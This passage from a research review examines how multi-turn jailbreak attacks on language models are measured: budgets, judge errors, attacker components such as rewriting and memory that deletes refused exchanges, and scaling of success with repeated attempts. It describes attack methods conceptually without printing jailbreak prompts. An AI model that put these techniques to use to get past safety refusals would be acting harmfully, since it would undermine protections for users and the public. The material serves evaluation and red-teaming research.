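Zhang and colleagues ran each attacker under a generous budget and a tight one, both with at most five turns. The generous budget allowed up to 50 interactions and roughly the same extras as the original methods, including five actors for ActorBreaker and ten strategies for X-Teaming. The tight budget allowed ten interactions, one actor or strategy, and no restarts.

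Against GPT-5, the budget of ten interactions lowered the success rates of Chain of Attack (from 81.1% to 45.9%) and ActorBreaker (from 35.2% to 15.1%), as well as that of X-Teaming. All three attackers depend on recovering from failed conversations, either by restarting with a new plan or by backtracking repeatedly, and the smaller budget leaves little room for that. Crescendo doesn't restart, and its success rate barely changed. Against GPT-4o, its rate rose by five percentage points on the smaller budget, but this is a difference of eight goals and is probably due to chance rather than any benefit from having fewer tries.

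The tight budget changed several limits at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether X-Teaming suffered from having fewer interactions or from losing nine of its ten strategies. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 5.7 points against GPT-5, but its interaction count may be incomplete because it tries out its opening request on the target before the conversation begins. Zhang and colleagues removed this check from a later experiment because it contacted the target outside the framework.

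### Three judges for the same conversations

In the budget experiment, each attacker's own judge determined success. Foot-in-the-Door uses a yes-or-no judge that counts a reply as a success if it gives specific harmful details, even with a warning. Chain of Attack also uses a yes-or-no judge, but with different instructions. The other three attackers use a five-point scale whose top score requires the target to fulfil the request without any deviation.

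Zhang and colleagues then had all three judges score the same conversations and counted a goal as achieved only if all three accepted it. Under this rule, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. The table shows, in percent, how the results against GPT-5 change with both budget and judge.

| Attacker | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
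|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With the tight budget and three judges, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second to last. On the other three targets, Crescendo comes first and X-Teaming second. Against GPT-4o, for example, Crescendo reaches 67.3% and X-Teaming 59.8%, while Chain of Attack drops from a leading 92.5% to 44.7%.

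This ranking is much fairer than one based on the published figures, but it still favours attackers that had a strict judge in their loop, because the three judges scored conversations that had already ended. If Foot-in-the-Door's lenient judge accepted a reply on the third turn, the attempt stopped there, and the attacker never used the remaining turns to try for a reply the stricter judges would have accepted. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker are affected less because they stop on the five-point scale, which consistently gave lower rates than the two yes-or-no judges. Foot-in-the-Door might score above 17.6% if it ran with a strict judge in its loop.

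The three judges are also not fully independent, because all of them use GPT-4o. Requiring them to agree removes successes that depend on one lenient set of instructions, but it doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-4o makes under all three sets.

### Stopping at the first success

An attacker that stops at the first accepted reply gives the judge a new chance to make a mistake with every reply. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a harmless reply with probability f, and its errors are independent. Over n judged replies from a target that never yields, the chance of at least one false success is

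1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the judge mislabels 2% of harmless replies as successes (f = 2%), the chance of at least one false success is 18% over ten judged replies and 64% over fifty. On 159 goals, that would produce about 29 reported successes with ten replies per goal, or 101 with fifty, against a perfectly robust target. The same error rate would be excellent if the judge read only one reply per goal.

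Real errors are not fully independent. If the whole 2% came from a few goals on which the judge always errs, the false successes would stay at 2% however long the attack ran. But an attacker that rewrites its messages to raise the judge's score may find the kinds of reply that the judge gets wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that even a judge set to temperature zero, which should make its output repeatable, can return different verdicts on the same text. An attack that stops at the first acceptance can then succeed on a chance verdict that a second reading would have reversed.

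Repeating a request can produce a high attack success rate even without an attacker agent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each harmful request, leaving the request unchanged. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while a Qwen3 judge with stricter scoring instructions found one for half of them. Judging errors accumulated over the 100 replies may account for part of that 50%, and the other half of the requests counted as successes only under the weaker judge.

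A judge that can end a run needs a very low false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it counts as successful attacks). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this the main criterion for choosing a judge, even if this lowers the success rate of every attack. It found that a keyword-based judge had a false-positive rate of 23% on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. If such errors were independent, a run of ten harmless replies would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false success.

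An overly strict judge also causes problems. When it misses a real success, the attacker continues, which wastes part of the budget and may lead the target to refuse. If the study then scores only the last reply, it doesn't count the earlier success, as happened with many of GOAT's successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several accepted replies per goal before counting a success. If half of the accepted replies are truly harmful, a single accepted reply has a 50% chance of being a real failure, and four independent ones have a 94% chance of including at least one. This is useful for finding vulnerabilities, but the extra sampling also gives the target more opportunities to fail. When measuring success rates, every target therefore has to get the same number of opportunities.

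The paper also corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 replies, had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. People labeled only replies that an automated judge had already accepted, so their labels can't be used to estimate how many real successes that judge missed.

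### When a judge errs more on one target than another

Judge errors distort even a test with a single reply per goal. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

They use it to compare two equally robust systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but makes different kinds of mistake on each system. Working back from their figures gives the error rates below.

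| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

A reader would conclude that System A is considerably safer. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

Something similar happens with real models. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attack, GCG, adds a machine-optimised string of text to a single request. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation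 tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2).

The two judges made different kinds of errors. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator had found for Llama 3, mostly replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool takes only the reply as input, without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The labels come from one person, so some may be wrong, but a refusal to help with a bomb is clearly not a successful attack. For judges that return a score, the success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one five-point judge, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5 did.

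The formula also shows that a judge's effect on the measured success rate depends on the true rate, so a single margin of error can't describe it. *ATTCK-R* uses the same judge to guide the attack and to decide whether it succeeded. Using human labels on 279 conversations, the paper estimates that this judge marks about 12% of harmless samples as harmful and misses about 15% of harmful ones, which it converts into an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. According to the formula, the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. The measured rate would be 16% for a robust target with a true rate of 5%, and 78% for a weak one with a true rate of 90%. Such a judge understates the difference between good and bad defences, and it overstates the success rate most for the most robust targets.

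If the error rates are known, a tester can reverse the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System B, so the false difference disappears. The error rates have to come from human-labelled replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.4, the denominator is 0.2, and each percentage point of sampling error in the measured rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

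The judge made different errors on Systems A and B, so one set of labelled replies is not enough for all targets. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and, where attacks differ, for each attack. For an attacker that stops early, the labelled sample also has to come from the replies on which it stopped, because the judge has already accepted those and its errors are more common among them than in a random sample of replies.

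### A better judge inside the loop

Since the judge also steers the attack, a more capable judge might produce better attacks. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with PAIR, the attacker that revises a single prompt. They kept the attacker model fixed, using Vicuna 7B in one series and Llama 3 8B in another, and changed only the judge in the loop. A HarmBench judge outside the loop scored the results.

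Panfilov and colleagues measured success in two ways. ASR@25 counts a goal if any of the 25 prompts succeeds. ASR@1 here counts a goal only if the prompt ranked highest by the in-loop judge succeeds, so it does not measure the success of a single attempt. More capable judges raised ASR@1 but left ASR@25 nearly unchanged. The attacker wrote about equally good prompts with every judge, but the better judges were better at picking out the successful ones. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that an expensive judge inside the loop is unnecessary, because a tester can select the prompts afterwards.

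The conclusion is less certain for conversations. PAIR sends every prompt to the target in a new conversation, so a bad score can't damage the next exchange. In X-Teaming or Crescendo, the judge's signal helps determine which exchanges stay in the conversation and when to retry, so one mistake can misdirect every later message. Feng and colleagues, who work with multi-turn attackers, argue that a small in-loop judge weakens an attack if its standards differ from those of the final judge. Both of Panfilov's attacker models were also fairly weak, and a stronger one might make better use of good feedback.

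The flat ASR@25 also depends on letting the attack continue and keeping all 25 results. An attacker that stops when its judge reports success may never write the prompt that would have worked. But keeping all 25 results gives the final judge 25 chances to mistake a harmless reply for a success. With a false-positive rate of 2% and independent errors, it would record a false success on about 40% of goals against a target that never complies.

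### A separate final judge

False successes become rare if a different judge reads only the reply on which the attacker stopped. In the earlier example, an in-loop judge with a 2% false-positive rate that reads fifty harmless replies has a 64% chance of stopping the attack on one of them. If a final judge with the same error rate checks that reply, the chance of a false success falls to 0.64 × 0.02, or about 1.3%. This works only if the two judges err independently. Using the same model with the same instructions twice would leave most of the false successes uncaught, so the final judge should be a different model, preferably with different instructions.

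In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using a fast scorer that guided the attacks and could stop them. Five models from five companies then read every reply the scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of them voted that it was. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the attack and target.

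The lowest shares, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Fable 5, both come from PAIR, which could try 12 revisions in each of 8 parallel streams and stopped at the first success. Low shares are what we would expect from the calculation for repeated judging. But repetition explains only part of the result, because an attack that makes a single persuasive rewrite also lost nearly half of its flagged successes against the same two models.

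With a panel of judges, someone still has to decide how many votes count as a successful attack, and that choice can change how the targets rank. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded most often against Opus 4.8, at 10.4% compared with 9.9% for Fable 5.1. When four votes were required, they succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, at 8.2% compared with 5.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. One of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, accepted only 20% of the flagged replies, while the others each accepted between 58% and 67%, so a four-vote rule often required all the others to agree. Adding judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people.

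The final judge also has to read whole replies. Franco found that, in a sample of unanimous successes, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content. A judge that sees only the opening would reject these.

A final judge that reads only flagged replies removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the in-loop judge missed, so Franco treats the published rates as lower bounds. It also can't restore the tries an attacker lost by stopping on a harmless reply. The tester could let the attack resume whenever the final judge rejects a flagged reply, but then that judge becomes the stopping rule and its own errors accumulate. It is cleaner to run every attempt to the same limit, have the in-loop judge choose one reply, and have the final judge score only that one. This takes more interactions and still depends on the in-loop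 judge choosing well. Testers can estimate what that judge misses by labelling a random sample of the replies it passed over, separately for each target.

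## What planning, rewriting and memory add to an attacker

When attackers have the same budget and judge, the remaining differences in success come mostly from the attacker agents themselves. Zhang and colleagues used MT-JailBench's interchangeable modules to test which part of the agent matters most. They started with Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from another attacker. They first replaced the module that writes messages, then the one that rewrites failed messages, then flow control, keeping the best version before moving on to the next module. The target was GPT-4o, and each attempt allowed five turns, three retries per turn and 20 interactions in all.

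The component that writes the attacker's messages mattered most for attack success. Crescendo's was the best of the five, and replacing it with another attacker's lowered success substantially. Choosing a good rewriting method and good flow control also raised success, but by less.

This ranking depends partly on how Zhang and colleagues adapted the parts to work together. They limited attackers that plan ahead to a single plan, although ActorBreaker and X-Teaming normally switch plans when one fails. Foot-in-the-Door lost one of its two kinds of repair, and Chain of Attack could still retry but could no longer backtrack. They also paired the rewriting methods only with the strongest writer, which probably left less to repair than a weak one would have.

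### CrescendoX and its two exceptions

Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control to make CrescendoX. They ran it against 21 targets under the same limits, and it had a higher success rate than both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of them. The table shows success rates for seven of the 21 targets, as percentages of the 159 HarmBench goals.

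| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52.2 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

Some of CrescendoX's 19 wins over Crescendo are tiny, such as its single-goal lead on Gemini 3 Pro. On seven targets, though, it won by more than 20 percentage points, which is too much for chance. Some of that gain may come from extra tries. X-Teaming's flow control retries more readily than Crescendo's, so CrescendoX probably uses more of the 20 interactions each is allowed.

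The two exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did better by ten and five goals, respectively. Either difference could be due to chance. X-Teaming's near-total failure on both models is harder to dismiss, especially since Feng and colleagues also measured 0% for X-Teaming against Haiku. Its rewriting and flow control may not help against these two targets. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the parts by testing them on GPT-4o, so the combination may not be the best one for other targets.

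The ranking of attackers therefore depends on the target. X-Teaming beats Crescendo on 8 of the 21 targets and loses on the other 13. A tester who picked X-Teaming because it did better on GPT-5 would find Haiku almost unbreakable.

Changing an attacker's parts can also reverse which target looks more robust. Both source attackers succeed less often against Qwen 3.5 Flash than against Qwen 3.5 Plus, but CrescendoX's success rate is 13 points higher against Flash.

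### Planning ahead or writing each message in response

Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message after reading the target's last reply, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain why they did best. But in Feng and colleagues' comparison of thirteen attackers, SEMA, which writes the whole conversation in advance, achieved an average of 67% of HarmBench goals across five targets. X-Teaming, the best of the untrained attackers that read replies, averaged 52%. ActorBreaker, which also plans everything in advance when its optional rewriting is off, averaged 10%, the lowest of the thirteen. SEMA's advantage evidently comes from its training rather than from planning ahead.

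Reading the target's replies helps an attacker only if it can use them well. Feng and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B as an attacker and looked at replies that came close to success, with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. After the attacker's next message, the score fell in 65.7% of cases and rose in 23.1%. The attacker tended to repeat the same message almost unchanged, and the target's polite redirections distracted it, which can't happen to an attacker that follows a finished plan.

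Reading the target's replies seems to help trained attackers most against targets they weren't trained on. SEMA and SEMA-Auto were both trained against Llama 3.1 8B, but only SEMA-Auto reads replies. On AdvBench, they did about equally well against that model, with 79.0% for SEMA and 77.5% for SEMA-Auto. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, which neither had trained against, SEMA reached 54.8% and SEMA-Auto 76.0%. Their training methods also differ, so reading replies may not explain the whole gap.

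Reading replies does not guarantee success after training either. The attacker from *Not All Turns Matter* responds to every reply. Feng and colleagues trained it directly against GPT-6 Astra, and it achieved 3.8% of HarmBench goals, compared with 26.4% for SEMA.

X-Teaming combines the two approaches by planning a strategy in advance and then improvising the messages. To see what the planned strategies contribute, Zhang and colleagues gave X-Teaming's message writer a new strategy on each of up to 15 runs. They compared it with Crescendo's writer, which kept one fixed strategy and relied on random variation in the model's output. Both used X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The success rate of X-Teaming's writer rose more slowly, but the two ended at about the same level.

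### Remembering what failed

An attacker agent that deletes refused messages keeps the target from seeing its failed attempts, but it may also lose its own record of them. R3, the attacker in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, avoids this by keeping notes outside the target's conversation. After each exchange, a judge returns a verdict, a risk score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. If the score isn't higher than the highest one accepted so far, the code deletes the exchange from the target's conversation. Whether or not the exchange was deleted, a separate model then updates a compact set of notes on what the attacker tried, why it failed and which approaches remain open. The attacker model writes its next message from these notes and never sees the full transcript.

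In the library assistant example, a refused question about alibis would be removed from the conversation. The notes might then read: "Refuses questions about individual suspects but freely answers questions about the author's technique."

R3 allows ten turns and ten retries, so a run can make at most 20 queries to the target. Crescendo, GOAT and ActorBreaker had the same cap, and deleted exchanges counted toward it. ASR@5 therefore covers up to 100 queries per goal for every attacker. The attacker models were Mistral Small and Mistral Large, both from February 2024. The table gives ASR@5 as a percentage for 90 HarmBench goals.

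| Target | R3 with the small model | R3 with the large model | Best other attacker with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 42.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.7 | 41.1 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 27.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.3 | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.1 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

On all six targets, the small model with R3 beat every other attacker running on the large model, although the capability-gap curve predicts an advantage for the larger model. On a second list of 15 goals from the original Crescendo study, the small model with R3 won on three targets, tied on one and lost on two. Each goal on that list accounts for 6.7 percentage points.

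The other attackers' rates are surprisingly low. Crescendo with Mistral Large achieved 4.4% against GPT-4o in a single run, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 79.3% with half as many interactions. Older attacker models, a different judge, different goals and the version of Crescendo used could all contribute to the gap. *Reject, Remember, Retry* describes Crescendo as forgetting whatever it deletes, but the original tool kept refused questions in the attacker model's notes. R3's lead over a full-strength Crescendo may therefore be smaller than reported.

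Comparing R3 with reduced versions of itself avoids this problem. The table averages the results of two tests with the large model, one on HarmBench against GPT-4o and one on the 15 Crescendo goals against Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Deletes failed exchanges | What the attacker knows about them | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3 | Yes | Compact notes | 51.1% |
| Explanations only | Yes | The judge's reasons, alongside the transcript | 48.3% |
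| No memory | Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No rejection | No | Compact notes | 35.6% |

Deleting failures without remembering them is hardly better than leaving them in the conversation, where the target keeps seeing its own refusals. An attacker with no memory of its failures probably tries similar messages again. The compact format may contribute little to success. The full version leads the one with plain explanations by 2.8 points, which is less than the 3.3 points that a single goal on the short list is worth, because that list counts for half of the average. The notes reduce the text used per task to 6,092 tokens, compared with 7,570 for the version without memory.

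Compression also has a drawback. In some failed attacks, the attacker kept changing the subject and the notes recorded the new subject as promising. An attacker whose notes describe the discussion of alibis as promising could use the rest of its budget on alibis and never return to the culprit.

Memory can also carry over from one goal to the next, as in PLAGUE. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a success rate of 93.3% with such a memory, 72.0% without it and 78.7% with stored entries picked at random. Most of the benefit therefore depends on finding the right entry. The memory also cut attempts per success from 25.4 to 12.1.

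### How little the score says about progress

R3's rule for rejecting turns assumes that a higher risk score means the attack is closer to success, but the logs offer little evidence for this. On HarmBench, attacks were two to five times as likely to succeed later once their score rose above 20, but further increases added little. On the Crescendo goals, the score predicted later success about as well as chance. The score mostly indicates whether the target has started to engage with the task.

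Very high scores could even hinder further progress. Of the conversations whose best score reached 80 or more without success, 8.7% went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those that peaked between 40 and 60. After a score of 90, almost nothing counts as an improvement, so the agent rejects one message after another until its retries run out. About half of R3's turns ended in rejection, and 68% to 94% of its multi-turn conversations, depending on the target, used up every retry.

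X-Teaming's flow control in MT-JailBench has a similar rule, so CrescendoX may stall in the same way. Rejecting only replies in the lowest range would be a simple remedy, but *Reject, Remember, Retry* leaves testing it to future work.

R3 can delete refused exchanges from the conversation because many programming interfaces let the caller supply the history with each request. A service that keeps its own record of those exchanges could remove this advantage, and R3's success rates wouldn't apply to it.

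### Stopping an attack partway

Cutting a plan short is another way to find out what it contributes. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, built an attacker that moves through five phases. It learns what the target can do, provokes a refusal, points out a contradiction between the two, recasts the goal as a legitimate task and asks for the complete content. They ran it on seven goals against each of six targets, for 42 attacks, and repeated the test with the later phases blocked. The lenient success rate counts attacks that produce at least one of three essential signs of usable harmful content, and the strict rate counts only those that produce all three.

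| Last phase allowed | Planned turns up to that point | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking a refusal | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Pointing out a contradiction | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Recasting the goal | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| Asking for the complete content | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

The large increase comes when the attacker is allowed to recast the goal. Each cap also shortens the conversation, but length alone is a poor explanation for this increase, because the three turns for pointing out a contradiction added 7 points and the next two turns added 62.

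The low rates in the first two rows partly result from the test's design. An attacker that stops after the second phase has just tried to provoke a refusal, and it can succeed only if the target reveals the content early. The test also cuts phases only from the end, so no version starts directly with the fourth phase, and we can't tell whether the first three help. In the tests of Foot-in-the-Door, dropping the mild early requests barely weakened the attack, so a shorter AMT-X might do nearly as well.

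Shen and colleagues tested each cap only once. Three runs of the full attack had strict rates between 66.7% and 78.6%, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

### Whether the turns matter or only the tries

Multi-turn attacks may succeed mostly because they give the target many chances to fail. In *AutoAdv* (2025), the attacker succeeded in 86% of cases with five turns and 35% with one, which the paper attributes to gradual steering. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would produce at least one success 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real tries aren't fully independent, because some goals are harder than others, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of steering from that of repetition.

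Several trained attackers hardly use their later turns. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median success came on the first turn against all four targets, though the training reward favoured early success. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one agent to manipulate another, reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. When Feng and colleagues raised the score a reply needed to count as a success in SEMA-Auto's training from 0.7 to 0.95, the average number of turns the attacker learned to use rose from 1.02 to 2.47, but the final rewards were almost identical.

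*Reject, Remember, Retry* used equal query limits, and its results are evidence against the sceptics' view that only the number of tries matters. On three of the six targets, a single R3 run of at most 20 queries succeeded on more HarmBench goals than any other attacker did in five runs. (The paper's discussion gives the number of targets as four, but its results support three.) The success rates of R3 with and without memory also differed by 15 points, although both versions had the same number of retries.

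That is good evidence against blind repetition, but it doesn't establish that the attack needs a conversation. PAIR also learns from its failures without holding a conversation, and an attacker that kept R3's notes and sent 20 separate single messages might do just as well. *Reject, Remember, Retry* compares R3 only with other multi-turn attackers and leaves an equal-budget comparison with repeated single-turn attacks to future work. *Not All Turns Matter* gives its single-turn attackers roughly as many calls to the target as its multi-turn ones, but its version of PAIR uses an untrained model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the conversation.

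## Reporting success as a curve over turns, attempts and compute

The dispute over turns and attempts is hard to settle partly because most studies publish only one success rate at one budget. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two such rates support a claim about which target is safer, or which attack is better, if they meet two conditions.

Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its estimand, which requires harmful goals and a judge whose errors don't favour one side. Conceptual coherence depends partly on how each study combines several tries at one goal into one verdict.

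Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which reached 89%, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG, which reached 31%, got one reply per goal. If each reply has a chance p of success and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one success in k replies is

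1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. A best-of-392 rate and a one-shot rate measure different quantities, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored GCG on 392 of the 500 candidate prompts it produced along the way.

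### Sending the plain request again

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 replies per request at every setting. About 20% of single replies succeeded at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls randomness. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above. Those small increases matter over 49 replies, because a 2% chance of success per reply gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

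They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same list, with about 50 tries each, the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The list includes requests for tips on adult dating apps, and 31% of its requests had already succeeded with a single reply to the plain request, which inflates both the 83% and the jailbreaks' rates. If an attack can't clearly beat repeated plain requests at the same budget, it adds nothing beyond the extra tries.

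### Two targets with the same rate

Suppose three library assistants are supposed to keep the endings of the same 100 detective novels secret. Assistant A has a 10% chance of revealing an ending each time a tester asks for it. Assistant B always reveals the same ten endings and never reveals the others. Assistant C always reveals the same twenty and never reveals the others. The table gives the percentage of endings that the tester obtains at least once.

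| Attempts per novel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 65 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 99 | 10 | 20 |

With one attempt, A and B look equally robust and C looks worst, but with ten, A is by far the worst. The curves of A and C cross between the second and third attempts, so a ranking based on one column holds only for that number of attempts. The repairs also differ, because B's developer can look for whatever the ten endings have in common, while A has a general weakness.

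*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is by counting a goal only if all k attempts succeed, which would reverse the result. With ten attempts, B would still score 10% and A practically zero. This rate can only fall as k grows, whereas ASR@k can only rise, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

Real targets lie between A and B. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that attacks achieved some goals on nearly every try, others rarely, and many not once in 100 tries. Published figures for commercial models show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

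Anthropic's system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also breaks success down by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With added safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The one-attempt figure alone would not have shown how much repeated attempts raise the success rate, or how much the safeguards reduce it when an attacker keeps trying.

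### Predicting success from fewer attempts

Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so researchers have looked for a formula that extends the curve. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which samples random variations of a request, proposed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and it let the researchers forecast the attack's success with a tenth of the samples.

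The chance that all N attempts at a single goal fail shrinks exponentially with N, much faster than the power law for the average across goals. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to the mix of goals. Attempts at easy goals succeed early, leaving the hard ones, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. A power law appears only if enough goals have very small chances of success. Llama 3 8B had too few such goals, and its curve didn't follow the power law.

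Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the goals' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. From n measured attempts per goal, the predicted rate at a larger N is

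ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose a tester reaches 60% of the goals with 100 attempts at each and estimates α at 0.3. The predicted success rate with 1,000 attempts at each is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. With this α, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of goals not yet reached.

On the 159 HarmBench goals, SABER used 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ instead gave an error of 12.04 points. This method assumes that a goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. But if the true chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, while 1,000 attempts will all fail only about 37% of the time.

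Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request initially succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, but overtook it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

SABER's formula rises to 100% if N is large enough, which would be wrong for a target like assistant B. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore adds a group of goals whose chance of success is exactly zero. But 100 attempts can't distinguish impossible goals from very difficult ones, so the size of that group is partly a guess. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself, finding that its exponent drifts as N grows. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results for 10,000 variations.

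Biroli also separates new variations of a request from repeated replies to the same variation, which studies often count together as attempts. Suppose one variation in ten always works and the rest never do. Ten replies to one randomly chosen variation then include at least one success 10% of the time, while one reply to each of ten randomly chosen variations does so 65% of the time. A multi-turn attacker can likewise replay an old plan or start a new one, so ASR@10 can refer to ten replays of one plan or to ten different plans.

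These formulas assume that attempts don't influence each other, so they shouldn't be applied to the turns of a conversation. Biroli explicitly excludes attackers such as PAIR that revise their prompts in response to replies. For a multi-turn attacker, the formulas can at most describe complete attempts that each start without memory of earlier ones.

### Fifteen rounds of Adaptive Adversaries

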